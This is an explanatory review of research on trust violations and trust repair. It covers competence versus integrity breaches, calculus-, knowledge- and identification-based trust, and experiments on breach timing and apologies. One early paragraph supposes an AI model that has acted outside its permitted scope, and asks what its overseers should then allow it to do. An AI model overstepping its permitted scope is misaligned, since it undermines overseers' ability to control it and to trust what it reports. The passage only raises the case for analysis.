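# How trust breaks and is repaired, by type of violation and stage of relationship

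## What are trust, a trust violation and trust repair?

Trust repair is the study of how much trust is lost when one person lets another down, and what restores it. Management scholars and organisational psychologists have done much of the research, which goes back about four decades according to *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022). One recurring claim is that the damage and the remedy depend on whether the breach showed a lack of ability or a lack of integrity. Another is that they depend on how far the relationship had developed before the breach.

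After an AI model has acted outside its permitted scope, its overseers, such as the developer's safety staff or a regulator, face a similar decision about what to let it do next. What reassures them may also differ from what gives them good reason to be reassured.

### Trust and its grounds

Suppose a manager at an accounting firm hands a client's tax return to a colleague and doesn't check the work. If the colleague gets it wrong, the manager answers to the client. *Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) defines trust as "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of what another person intends or will do, and later researchers on trust repair adopted this definition. In the example, the manager is the trustor, the party who trusts, and her colleague is the trustee, the party she trusts.

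Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had defined trust in much the same way three years earlier, but added that the trustor's willingness doesn't depend on being able to monitor or control the trustee. They take being vulnerable to mean having something important to lose. They also distinguish trust, which is the manager's willingness to take the risk, from the act of taking it by handing over the file.

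This rules out several things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for harming him. He takes no real risk, so he doesn't need to trust the colleague. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but her staff won't trust her with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, a trustor can reduce her risk by monitoring the trustee, but past some threshold, the more she monitors, the less she trusts.

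The definition has two parts, which researchers measure separately. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) calls them trusting beliefs and trusting intentions. Trusting beliefs are what the manager thinks of the accountant's ability and integrity. Trusting intentions are the risks she is willing to take on him, such as hiring him or giving him certain clients. Beliefs influence intentions, so the two usually move together, but not always. A manager may think an accountant fairly capable and still keep him away from the firm's largest client, because a mistake there would do more harm. Experiments that end with a questionnaire measure only stated intentions, and a participant who says she would hire someone may not actually do so.

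What should the beliefs be about? Mayer and colleagues went through earlier lists of what makes a person trustworthy, some of them with as many as ten items, and boiled them down to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. The domain matters: a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to ring an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee holds to principles she finds acceptable. (They point out in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has nearly the same list, with intelligence, goodwill and character as the things an audience looks for in a speaker.)

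Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well is able to help her but may not. One known for honest dealing may know too little to be useful. Even a mentor who is both knowledgeable and honest may feel no attachment to her, and she would then be unwise to confess her mistakes to him, since he might use the information for the company's good at her expense. A kind mentor without political sense could seriously harm her career. A shortfall in any one of the three can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues leave open how low each can go before trust fails.

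Integrity in this literature depends partly on the trustor, because its definition requires principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A trustor who rejects the principle of pursuing profit at all costs won't credit someone with integrity for sticking to it. If an accountant shades a return in his client's favour, the client may see him as loyal, while the next firm that considers hiring him may see him as crooked.

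Trustors also differ in how readily they trust someone they know nothing about. Mayer and colleagues call this fairly stable trait the propensity to trust. Researchers disagree about how much people trust strangers at first. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes early experimenters who assumed that trust starts at zero, and later ones who watched people stake money on strangers with little sign that they would get any back. Kim and colleagues agree with those who expect high initial trust and explain it by people's own disposition, the protection of laws and regulations, or the good reputation of a group the stranger belongs to. Such trust can be fragile because it rests on untested assumptions.

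### The same act, two violations

A trust violation is an event that leads the trustor to think the trustee has failed to meet her expectations. This can happen even when the trustee has done nothing, since people readily believe unproven accusations. An accusation they believe can lower trust much as a proven breach would. Violations seem to be common. In a 1994 study by Robinson and Rousseau, cited by Kim and colleagues, 55 per cent of respondents reported that their employer had violated a psychological contract, the unwritten understanding of what employer and employee owe each other.

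Kim and colleagues built their experiment on an example that shows the central distinction. An accountant files a tax return that understates a client's income from capital gains. One explanation is that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and the other is that she knew them and filed the false figure on purpose.

The same incorrect tax return can be a competence violation or an integrity violation, depending on how the trustor explains it. It is a competence violation if she thinks the accountant acted out of ignorance and attributes the breach to a lack of skill or knowledge. It is an integrity violation if she thinks the false figure was intentional and attributes it to principles she finds unacceptable, such as a readiness to deceive. She usually has to infer the cause, and the same hearsay about an incorrect return can support either explanation. The accountant has good reason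 to encourage the more favorable one.

Real violations often involve both competence and integrity. An accountant who knew that her grasp of the rules was shaky, and filed anyway without asking anyone, has shown a gap in her knowledge and also something about her standards. The two-way split also leaves out benevolence. Kim and colleagues reasonably chose competence and integrity as two of the most important qualities in judging trustworthiness, but this leaves no obvious place for a skilled and honest accountant who doesn't care about a client and so never mentions a deduction the client could have claimed.

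### What the trust was resting on

The claim about the stage of a relationship relies on different terms, which describe why the trustor trusts. Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin proposed three bases of trust in 1992, and Lewicki and Bunker reworked them into stages in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (1996).

In calculus-based trust, a person trusts someone because the trustee has more to gain by honoring that trust than by breaking it. For example, a manager may trust a new contractor to finish on time because the contractor wants the next job and knows that others would hear about a missed deadline.

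Knowledge-based trust comes from knowing the trustee well enough to predict what they will do. For example, an analyst who has worked beside a colleague for two years knows which reports he will finish unprompted and which he will need reminding about.

Identification-based trust rests on shared values and aims, which let each party act for the other. For example, a company founder might send her co-founder to negotiate a sale alone and without instructions because they both want the same thing from the deal.

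In the stage model, every working relationship starts with trust based on calculation. Many develop trust based on knowledge of the other person, and only a few reach trust based on identification. Many relationships stop at an early stage for good reasons. A customer doesn't need a deeper bond with a dry cleaner who returns clean shirts at a fair price, and a client's trust in his stockbroker depends heavily on the laws that bind the broker. Lewicki and Bunker also say that the damage from a breach depends on the stage at which it happens.

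The evidence for three distinct bases is mixed. Lewicki and colleagues report that a 1998 questionnaire study distinguished the three, though its results on knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi later dropped the calculus-based measure because its items were not consistent with one another when people answered about different kinds of relationship; the other two measures performed better. It is probably safest to treat the bases as useful descriptions of why people trust, without assuming that a score shows a relationship's stage.

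Researchers also disagree about predictability. Lewicki and Bunker argue that it builds trust even when the predictable behavior is a fault. For example, a friend who says seven o'clock and reliably turns up at half past is, to that extent, easier to trust. Mayer and colleagues deny that predictability is enough, using the example of a boss who reliably punishes people for bringing bad news. Both examples seem right, because predictability helps when you can live with the behavior you predict. You can plan around a friend being half an hour late, but you could lose your job if you bring that boss bad news.

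The work on competence and integrity and the work on stages also use the word "trust" for slightly different things. In the work on stages, Lewicki and Bunker take their definition from Boon and Holmes, who define trust as confident expectations about another person's motives. An accountant who misreads the tax code has good motives, so it is hard to say what her mistake violates under that definition. Findings from the two bodies of work will therefore probably not fit together perfectly.

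### Repair, and whether anyone deserves it

After a breach, or an accusation of one, the trustee can respond with words, actions or both. Apologies and denials are verbal responses that require little of the trustee. An apology admits responsibility for the breach and expresses regret, while a denial states that the allegation is untrue and so does neither. The accountant might apologise by saying that she filed the wrong return, that she is sorry and that it won't happen again, or she might deny the allegation and blame it on office politics at her old firm.

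In *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression*, Dirks, Kim and colleagues (2011) contrasted apologies with substantive responses, which are repairs made by action. They studied two forms, penance and regulation. As penance, the accountant might pay the client's penalty out of her own pocket. As regulation, she might agree that a second person will check every return she files. If that reviewer would catch any false figure, the manager is less vulnerable and can safely give the accountant work while trusting her no more than before. An observer who sees only that the accountant is back at her desk could easily mistake this for restored trust.

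Kim and colleagues define trust repair efforts as attempts to make the trustor's beliefs and intentions more positive after she perceives a violation. Sharma and colleagues define repair by its result, as any rise in trust above the level just after the breach, and consider it complete when trust returns to its level before the breach. If a manager's trust in an accountant was 6 on a seven-point scale, fell to 2 after the false return and rose to 4 after an apology, it was partly repaired. A report that a response "repaired trust" may mean only that trust partly recovered, so it helps to ask how far the score fell and how much of the fall it made up. Repair can also be partial when the manager thinks better of the accountant again but still won't give her the files.

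Kim and colleagues give several reasons why rebuilding trust may be harder than building it. A stranger gets the benefit of the doubt, but a breach takes that away, so trust may drop below its starting level and have further to climb. The trustee must then overcome bad expectations as well as create good ones. The breach also tends to stay in the trustor's mind and keep trust low, whatever the trustee does afterwards.

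Repair, on either definition, is a change in the trustor, so trust can be repaired whether or not the trustee deserves it. Trust is warranted when the trustee has the ability and integrity that the trustor relies on, or at least when the trustor's evidence gives her good reason to think so. An accountant who filed a false return on purpose and then persuades her new manager to trust her has repaired trust completely, but the manager is worse off. An innocent accountant whom nobody believes deserves trust but doesn't get it. Mayer and colleagues describe the same mismatch in people's general habits. Some people repeatedly trust where most observers would see no grounds for it, and others hold back even when the circumstances would support trusting.

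An experiment that finds more trust after a denial shows how people respond to denials, but not whether the people who made them were honest. Some repairs can both increase trust and give people better grounds for it. If an accountant passes an examination in the tax rules she got wrong, her manager may feel better about her and has better reason to. The manager would learn much less from the examination if the accountant had known the rules all along.

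## How is a breach said to hurt trust at each stage of a relationship?

When a colleague lets someone down, what she loses depends on whether she trusted him because of his self-interest or because of years of friendship. Lewicki and Bunker built their account of breaches on this idea in two chapters, published in 1995 and 1996. They reworked the three bases of trust from Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin's paper, *Business on a Handshake*, and their changes affect what a breach can do.

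### From deterrence to stages

Shapiro and her colleagues described deterrence as the first basis of trust between business partners. A supplier keeps his word because he would otherwise lose the account or suffer some retaliation. Lewicki and colleagues read them as placing the start of trust below zero, since at first each partner mostly wants protection from the other. Repeated dealings and dealings in several areas at once strengthen deterrence. So does what Shapiro and her colleagues called "reputation as hostage," by which they meant that others in the trade will hear about a partner who cheats.

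Knowledge of a partner comes from regular contact and from a kind of courtship, in which each side learns how reliable the other is and whether they are compatible. Identification grows when they work in the same place, make something together or adopt a common name. Shapiro and her colleagues advised partners to build deterrence and knowledge at the same time, because somebody who learns a lot about you can harm you if they have nothing to lose by misusing it.

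Lewicki came to the subject through talks with Sheppard and a chapter he and Bunker wrote for a volume in honor of Morton Deutsch, the psychologist who had trained him. In Gillespie's *Trust dynamics and repair*, a June 2017 interview, he recalls that almost all earlier theory treated trust as a one-off market exchange, such as a sale. He and Bunker wanted to understand longer relationships too, and often used marriages, partnerships and old friendships as examples.

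Lewicki and Bunker renamed deterrence-based trust "calculus-based trust" because people weigh what they stand to gain from a relationship as well as what they would lose by cheating. Shapiro and her colleagues had wavered over whether the three bases of trust were separate or grew out of one another, but Lewicki and Bunker treated them as stages.

Lewicki and colleagues say that moving up a stage changes what the trustor looks for, which they call a "frame change". A trustor who is still calculating attends to the differences between herself and the trustee and stays alert to possible violations. As she gets to know him, she begins to notice what they have in common. At the last stage, she has to balance the identity they share against her own. This is probably the most useful part of the model for thinking about breaches, because it implies that a late breach comes when the trustor's attention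 is elsewhere, whereas an early one confirms a worry she already had.

### The same leak in three relationships

Suppose a department head shows a colleague a plan to merge two teams. Nobody else may see it until the board has voted. Within a week both teams are talking about it, and the colleague admits he passed it on.

In the first version of the story, he joined the company two months ago and needs her recommendation for a promotion. She showed him the plan because she thought he would lose more than he could gain by leaking it. She was wrong. Maybe he cared less about the promotion than she thought, or somebody on one of the teams had more to offer him, or he didn't expect to get caught.

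The department head hasn't lost much else. Wiethoff, who wrote a 2001 handbook chapter on trust and its repair with Lewicki, describes trust that rests on calculation alone as "tentative and partial" in *Trust*, an article for librarians. The victim has little feeling invested, so she may well walk away. If the department head stays, she will probably want new terms, such as showing him only the pages he needs.

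Wiethoff thinks a sincere apology is perhaps the most important way to repair such a breach, together with an explanation good enough to justify the lapse. Even then, she expects the victim to watch the next few dealings closely. An apology is a slightly odd remedy here, because if the department head trusted him for what he stood to lose, his regret doesn't change what he stands to lose next time, whereas a written confidentiality agreement with a penalty would. The apology may still help if it shows that he now understands the consequences, or if the department head was never relying on incentives alone.

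The leak may also have prevented a friendship from developing, though she may never notice. Lewicki and colleagues list an earlier violation among the reasons some relationships stay at the calculating stage.

In the second version the two have worked together for three years. She has seen him keep quiet about two earlier reorganisations, and she showed him the plan because she thought she knew what he would do with it. The leak shows that prediction was wrong and casts doubt on others she based on the same three years. Wiethoff names only calculus-based and identification-based trust, so has no separate account of this stage. But the definition of knowledge-based trust suggests that the department head would next look for the cause.

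If he thought the board had already voted, she can keep most of what she believed about him and add that he doesn't always check dates. If he traded the plan for a favor, she has misread him for three years and may also start to wonder about the two reorganisations. In *Why don't I trust you now?*, a scenario experiment with 120 managers, trust fell more when the managers thought the trustee had not wanted to honor their trust. This result belongs to attribution theory, the study of how people explain behavior.

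She may also have known less about him than she thought. Lewicki and colleagues quote earlier work by Lewicki, according to which people need to meet often, over a long time and in varied circumstances for a relationship to mature, and learn less about each other if any of these is missing. He had kept quiet about other people's jobs for three years, but she couldn't tell from that how he would behave when a friend's job was at risk.

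Repair at this stage requires an explanation that makes him predictable again. But suppose he explains, truthfully, that he tells his brother everything and always will. She can now predict him perfectly, so on Lewicki and Bunker's view of predictability her trust should recover, yet she would be foolish to show him another plan. Their own 1996 chapter cites the sociologists Lewis and Weigert for the point that trust is confidence in the face of risk and not "mere predictability".

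In the third version, the two built the department together and routinely speak for each other in meetings. She showed him the plan because she thought of it as theirs. Wiethoff, citing Lewicki and Bunker's 1995 chapter, writes that people who share an identity can take a breach as a direct challenge to their most central values. The victim is likely to feel angry, violated or even foolish. Lewicki similarly told Gillespie that a victim betrayed in a high-trust relationship is surprised and also loses face, because she sees how naive she has been.

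A confidentiality agreement would do little to help the department head now. She wants to know whether the man who broke her trust ever cared about the same things she did. Wiethoff expects their conversation to focus on his motives, and says that he must convince her he still shares her goals and values, and that the two must then discuss their feelings, recommit themselves and keep that commitment over a long period. Wiethoff also cites studies of close relationships in which people who couldn't or wouldn't talk about a major problem were more likely to end the relationship than continue it.

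Living up to it probably means giving something up. Lewicki and colleagues describe research by Rusbult and her co-workers on close couples, in which partners come to aim for what is best for both. A committed partner accommodates the other and makes sacrifices, and the other notices and becomes more trusting. If that also holds after a breach, the colleague would do better to take on some of the trouble the leak caused than to talk about loyalty.

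Some leaks don't fit this third version well. He may have leaked the plan because he thought the merger would wreck the department they had built. In that case he acted behind her back for something they both cared about, and it is hard to say whether he abandoned their shared aims or took them more seriously than she did. Or he may have accidentally left the plan on a train, which breaks a confidence but doesn't challenge anyone's values, however close the two of them are.

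### Chutes and Ladders

Lewicki and Bunker compared building trust to climbing the ladders in the children's board game Chutes and Ladders (Snakes and Ladders in Britain), and a breach to sliding back down a chute. According to Lewicki and colleagues, researchers who study cooperation in laboratory games describe a similar pattern, in which trust grows gradually as each player returns the other's cooperation and drops sharply when one of them stops. The comparison also suggests that a closer relationship has further to fall. In line with this, *When Trust Backfires* found in experiments that players who started with low trust tolerated early defections more readily than players who started with high trust.

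Lewicki told Gillespie that he and Bunker realized the comparison didn't work for long relationships, which are much more complex. A counter stands on one square at a time, but people who have known each other for years trust each other in some matters and not in others. Lewicki says he trusts his wife to look after their children but not to tidy his office, because she might throw out a research paper that looks like trash. After the leak, the department head may still ask her colleague for advice about budgets but stop showing him anything the board hasn't approved. Lewicki and colleagues cite a field study in Italy, where journalists cultivated politicians as sources but distrusted them enough to check what they said before publishing it.

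A disturbance doesn't always lower trust. *Plain Sailing or Choppy Water?* uses the term "relational threat" for something that unsettles an established relationship without necessarily damaging it. Lewicki thinks that even the healthiest relationship should contain some caution, and that people should talk about small changes as they appear, such as a partner going quiet at dinner. He expects breaches that come without warning to be the hardest to repair.

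Caution can also be useful at work. Lewicki and colleagues cite Langfred's 2004 study of self-managing teams, in which members who trusted each other highly were reluctant to check each other's work. The team's performance could suffer when members also had a lot of individual autonomy.

Lewicki and his co-authors predicted that repairing trust would take longer than building it, because a violation gives the victim reasons for distrust. *Plain Sailing or Choppy Water?* adds that trust often recovers only partly.

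### What the violator and the victim have to do

Lewicki and Bunker's repair process asks something of both parties. NOBL's *How to Rebuild Trust in the Workplace*, a consultancy's guide that adapts their steps, begins by telling the violator to acknowledge the breach, if possible before anyone else has to raise it, and then to find out what caused it. Anecdote, another consultancy, gives a fuller sequence that starts the same way, which it found in a paper from work on reconciliation in South Africa. The violator has to:

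1. recognise that a violation has happened, and say so;
2. work out what caused it, and admit to being the cause;
3. admit that the act did damage;
4. take responsibility for the effects.

The colleague would tell the department head that he gave the plan to a friend on one of the teams, admit that this made people worry about their jobs, and accept responsibility for that worry. The last step is easy to skip, because someone can admit to breaking a rule and still treat everything that followed as bad luck.

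The department head has to decide whether to continue the relationship with him. If she does, she has to hear his explanation and judge whether it is good enough. If the two shared an identity before the breach, Wiethoff argues that accepting the apology isn't enough, and that she should also say how she feels and recommit to the relationship.

These steps suit someone who did what the victim thinks he did. A colleague whom the department head wrongly suspects can't honestly take the second one. A practised liar could also perform all four well, since they require only words. They may restore her trust, but they give her little reason to think he will keep the next plan to himself, unless he finds a cause that somebody can fix.

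Lewicki himself doubts that anyone knows how well such repairs work. He told Gillespie that researchers give quite firm advice based on very short studies, which don't show whether a full apology returns trust to its earlier level or whether the violator must also offer "roses and candy". He would like researchers to follow real relationships for a long time and compare them with relationships in which nobody attempts a repair.

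### Do the three bases hold up?

In the 1998 questionnaire study that distinguished the three bases of trust, Lewicki and Stevenson asked people about two of four relationships: with a good co-worker, with the person they trusted most, with someone who had seriously violated their trust, and with a professional contact. The three scores still tended to rise and fall together. Identification scored highest for the most trusted person, and calculus for the professional contact.

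The study compared different relationships and didn't follow any one of them over time. Its result fits equally well with trust developing in stages and with people trusting their spouses and their stockbrokers for different reasons from the start.

McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi's three studies came closer to a test. Lewicki and colleagues report that the calculus scale, which the researchers eventually dropped, had mostly measured deterrence and barely covered the gains that Lewicki and Bunker had added to Shapiro's idea. A more balanced version did no better. The relationships compared in the studies again included one with someone who had violated the respondent's trust, so the scale's failure matters for breaches in particular.

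Their last study followed relationships over time and found that trust developed. It measured trust based on knowledge and identification, along with a newer measure of emotional attachment, and the three predicted different outcomes. But because it didn't measure calculus-based trust, it couldn't show people moving from calculation to knowledge, the first transition between stages.

Weak measures are common in this field. A review by McEvily and Tortoriello, cited by Lewicki and colleagues, found that researchers had used only 11 of 119 measures of trust in more than one study.

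By 2017 Lewicki had given up a different basis, knowledge-based trust, which he told Gillespie "has been tabled" (put aside). It had been the hardest of the three to measure, and he and Bunker eventually decided that knowledge was a dimension of the relationship. A researcher can measure how well one person predicts another, but in Lewicki's view such knowledge drives trust but isn't a form of it.

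Lewicki's 2017 choice to keep calculus-based trust and drop knowledge-based trust fits oddly with the data, since his studies with McAllister and Chaturvedi did the reverse. His argument is mostly conceptual, and it seems right as far as it goes, since the department head can know that the man will tell his brother everything and still not trust him with a plan. But it doesn't fix the problems with the calculus scale. Lewicki concedes that both of the bases he kept still need work, and he thinks identification in particular needs a tighter definition.

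### If two bases remain

Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues had already used only two forms of trust in 1998. In their diagram, trust based on calculation becomes a smaller share of the whole as a relationship develops, while "relational trust", which comes from repeated dealings and attachment, grows. Lewicki calls this a simpler way to represent the kinds of trust that he and Bunker had described. But when Gillespie asked him whether his two remaining bases of trust were the ends of a continuum, he said no and called it "yes/and", meaning that a relationship can have both. Two new colleagues may trust each other immediately because they share a profession or a nationality, before either has any information to base a calculation on, and a long marriage still involves transactions.

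That brings him back towards the account by Shapiro and her colleagues, in which several bases of trust could coexist in one relationship at different strengths. It also means that the stages no longer have a fixed order. If identification can come early, the length of a relationship doesn't determine what a breach will destroy. A leak in the second month can feel like a betrayal, while one in the tenth year may be a broken bargain that both parties soon get over.

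The idea that a breach damages whatever the trustor was relying on still holds, as does the advice to fit the repair to the damage. A confidentiality agreement gives the colleague a reason to keep the next plan quiet, but the department head learns nothing from it about what he wants. A frank talk may convince her that they still want the same things, but he may be as tempted to leak as before. Wiethoff argues that partnerships need both kinds of trust. If so, a leak that hurts both will need both repairs.

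The search for causes also remains, but it is no longer tied to a middle stage. The department head can't tell whether she misjudged his incentives or his loyalty until she knows why he leaked the plan.

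## Does a longer or closer relationship soften a breach or make it worse?

When someone who has kept many confidences breaks one, his good record may soften the breach, because the victim weighs one bad act against many good ones. Or it may make the betrayal feel worse, because she expected more of him and had relied on him for more. The stage model gives more support to the second possibility, since a closer relationship has more trust to lose.

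Researchers have found evidence for both the cushion and the betrayal hypotheses. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what they studied. Some changed the number of good acts before the breach, while others looked at the victim's initial trust or how strongly she identified with a group or employer.

### A breach at the very start

Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008), in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, varied only the timing of the breach. They had 138 undergraduates play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a computer. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates. A player who cooperates risks being exploited, so the researchers treat cooperation as trusting behavior.

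The other player was really a program. It defected in rounds 1 and 2 for one group of participants, in rounds 6 and 7 for another, and in rounds 11 and 12 for a third. It never defected for a control group. After its two defections, it cooperated for the next 30 rounds, whatever the participant did. After 20 of those rounds, participants learned that 10 remained. Cooperation is riskier when the end is in sight, because a player who defects late has little retaliation to fear. The researchers repeated the experiment with 108 new participants and also asked them about their feelings and impressions as they played.

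| When the partner defected | Cooperation in the last 10 rounds, first experiment | Cooperation in the last 10 rounds, second experiment | Rating of the partner's trustworthiness out of 7, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% | 4.57 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% | 5.19 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% | 5.07 |
| Never | 88% | 83% | 6.28 |

Participants whose partner defected immediately cooperated least at the end of both experiments. In the first, they trailed the late-breach group by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large gap for this kind of research. It is less clear how much good history a partner needs. Five good rounds did not reliably protect cooperation in the first experiment, but in the second they protected it nearly as well as ten.

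Earlier cooperation seems to have softened the breach, but simple averaging can't explain the effect. When participants learned that the end was near, the partner who defected immediately had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds (91 per cent), and the one who defected late in 30 of 32 (94 per cent). Someone who only counted good and bad acts would have trusted the two about equally.

Lount and colleagues think the order matters because an early bad act shapes how people see everything after it. Their second experiment supports this, since participants' impressions of the partner just after the breach statistically accounted for the effect of timing on later cooperation, while their anger did not. Those first impressions were reasonable, because participants in the immediate-breach group had seen only two defections. Their persistence is harder to justify, since after 20 rounds of unbroken cooperation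 these participants still rated their partner about half a standard deviation lower than the control group did.

In behavioral and brain-imaging experiments, Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2013, *Effect of relationship experience on trust recovery following a breach*) also found that people recovered trust more easily when they had more experience of the relationship before the breach. Komorita and Mechling (1967) found that players took longer to return to mutual cooperation after an early defection than after a later one.

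### Cooperation came back faster than trust

The last column of the table gives less support to the cushion hypothesis. After a late breach, participants' cooperation recovered to the level of the control group, but their trusting beliefs did not. They rated their partner's trustworthiness at 5.07, much closer to the 4.57 given by participants whose partner had defected immediately than to the control group's 6.28.

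Players still stood to gain from cooperating after a breach, and Lount and colleagues suspect that much of their cooperation depended on that gain. A player who cooperated for this reason would be back to what the stage model calls calculus-based trust, if she trusted her partner at all.

The final round should help to separate the two, because nobody can retaliate after it. When the researchers combined their experiments, participants who had experienced any breach cooperated less in that round than those who hadn't, and the researchers concluded that trust had not fully returned. But the difference was small (0.22 standard deviations), and they had not predicted it. The reported p-value of .04 is for a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .08, above the usual cut-off of .05.

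Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A player who is certain that her partner will cooperate in the last round still earns more by defecting. If she cooperates, she may trust him, but she may also just want to be fair.

Outside the laboratory, two colleagues who work together again after a late breach may do so only because they need each other. Whether they trust each other again could become clear when a project ends or when one of them gets an offer from another company.

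### When the later breach hurts more

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) reports results that point the other way. Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma, against a partner who defected twice after either 5 or 15 cooperative rounds. According to Lount and colleagues, participants let down early sent calm messages, mostly about the economics of the game, while those let down later sounded surprised and emotional, and wrote about trust. Participants also cooperated less after the late breach than after the early one.

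The two sets of results may be compatible, because the partner in Bottom's experiment never defected at the start. A breach might do most harm at first contact, least after a short run of good behavior, and more again once the players count on each other. This is a guess, since neither experiment covered the whole range. In the second experiment by Lount and colleagues, participants were about equally angry after 5 and after 10 good rounds, so any renewed increase in harm would have to come after more than 10.

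Bottom and colleagues also varied whether the partner admitted or denied that he had meant to defect. The participant could see that the partner had defected, so he could dispute only his intention, which is narrower than denying the breach outright.

Earlier research on how people react to unfair treatment suggested that denying intent would work better than admitting it. Admitting intent worked better in short interactions, but after a longer one it seemed to make things worse. Participants reacted even more negatively to a late defection when the partner wrote, "I'm sorry but I couldn't help seeing the possibilities."

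After five rounds, a frank admission mostly confirms what the participant already suspected, and she may give her partner some credit for candor. After fifteen, she learns that someone she had begun to rely on was tempted all along. If he denies intent and she believes him, she can keep her earlier view of him. But her feelings about an admission don't show that a denial would have restored more cooperation, and a partner who defected on purpose would have to lie to deny it.

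Fifteen rounds is also a very short relationship. Bottom and colleagues say they studied initial interactions, and Lount and colleagues concede that ten rounds can't reproduce the feelings of people who have worked together for a week, let alone a year.

### What the victim expected at the start

*When Trust Backfires* offers another explanation for the mixed results. It found that people with low initial trust were more tolerant of early defections but less tolerant of late ones, while people with high initial trust showed the reverse pattern.

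People who start out wary expect others to be wary too. If a new partner defects early by withholding cooperation, they may think the partner is protecting himself, as they would. But they also look for close, secure relationships as protection against exploitation, so a late defection comes from inside the relationship that was supposed to keep them safe. Trusting people don't have self-protection ready as an explanation for an early defection, but they can treat a late one as an exception.

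The researchers compared high and low trust in three ways. They used prompts to put participants in a more or less trusting frame of mind, measured how trusting participants generally were, and compared the United States with Japan. The results from the prompts are the best evidence that trust itself caused the difference, because people with different personalities or from different countries differ in many ways besides trust.

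In the experiments by Lount and colleagues, participants read a short tutorial on the benefits of cooperation before playing. The tutorial was meant to make them start cooperatively, but it probably also raised their expectations of their partner. If so, an immediate defection would be the kind that trusting people find hardest to excuse. Had the students started out suspicious, the first two defections might have done much less harm.

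Evidence from real jobs fits this pattern. In a study published in 1996, Robinson followed 125 newly hired managers for 30 months. She measured their trust in their employer when they were hired, and later asked whether the employer had broken its promises. After a breach, trust fell less among managers who had started with high trust. *When Trust Backfires* would predict that these managers would be forgiving, because they were let down some way into the relationship.

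Managers with high initial trust were also less likely to report a breach. Perhaps their employers treated them better, but the managers may also have overlooked or excused broken promises. In that case, their trust protected their employers more than it protected the managers. People can give the benefit of the doubt so freely that they stop learning from what the other party does.

### Committed people and loyal customers

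The betrayal hypothesis has more support when researchers look at commitment. In 1992 Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider studied employees who had kept their jobs through layoffs and citizens who had dealt with the legal authorities. The people who reacted worst had been highly committed to the institution beforehand and then felt it had treated them unfairly. Grégoire and Fisher similarly found in 2008 that the better customers' relationship with a company had been, the more betrayed they felt when it violated norms of fairness.

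These findings and Robinson's can both be right because the studies measured different things. An employee may trust her employer to pay the promised bonus without feeling that the company is part of who she is. If it doesn't pay, she may put it down to a bad year. A committed employee may also see the same decision as a sign that the company never valued her as she valued it.

High trust before a breach can also act as a cushion even when it leads to a larger fall. Suppose one employee's trust drops from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale after a breach, while another's drops from 3 to 2. The first employee's trust fell twice as far, which looks like betrayal, but it is still two points higher than the second's. A researcher would conclude that high trust made the breach worse if she measured only the fall, but that it helped if she measured only the final level.

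*Dynamic Trust Processes After Violation*, a master's thesis (Fulmer, 2010), tracked both the fall and the recovery of trust using the investment game. One player decides how much money to entrust to another, who can return some of it or keep it, and repeated rounds give a running measure of trust. Fulmer varied the size of the violation and whether the trustee belonged to the participant's group. She also measured how strongly participants identified with the group and how connected they saw themselves as being to other people in general.

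Belonging to the same group could soften a breach or make it worse. People tend to think well of fellow members and may explain away what they do. But they may also treat a member who behaves badly as a disgrace to the group, which psychologists call the "black sheep effect".

Fulmer found the black sheep effect only among participants who identified strongly with the group and saw themselves as closely bound to others. After a large violation by a fellow member, they lost more trust, lost it faster, and regained it more slowly than after a small one. The pattern disappeared when the violator was an outsider, or when participants who saw themselves as closely bound to others did not identify with the group.

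That gives some support to Wiethoff's view that a breach between people with a shared identity directly challenges what they value. But the comparison is between large and small violations inside the group, so it doesn't show that people generally forgive outsiders more easily. Among the most attached members, the size of the violation mattered a great deal, and they may still have been somewhat lenient about a small one.

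### Deciding whether to carry on

A victim can stop being angry with someone and still decide never to deal with him again. In *The Road to Reconciliation*, Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki (2004) therefore studied a step that comes before restored trust, the victim's willingness to work on repairing the relationship, which they call willingness to reconcile. In their example, a supplier delivers a manufacturer's parts two days late. The manufacturer can get over her irritation and take her business elsewhere, or consider another deal with the supplier.

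In one study, participants judged descriptions of broken promises in business relationships. These varied in how good the past relationship had been, how likely another violation was, and what the offender did to make amends. By comparing a participant's answers across many descriptions, researchers can estimate how much weight she gives each feature. The features of the relationship together mattered about as much as the offender's efforts. A good apology from a supplier with a history of poor service therefore addresses only part of the problem.

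Tomlinson and colleagues found that a good past relationship helped the offender more when the violation was large. This seems to conflict with Fulmer's results, in which the most attached participants responded harshly to large violations. But Tomlinson's team studied arm's-length business relationships, where a good past mostly means that earlier deals went well. A manufacturer can have ten good years with a supplier without feeling any shared identity with them.

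The participants had only read that the past relationship was good. Someone who reads about ten good years with a supplier may be more forgiving than someone who lived through them, because she has never depended on him. She could also be less forgiving, because she has no affection for him.

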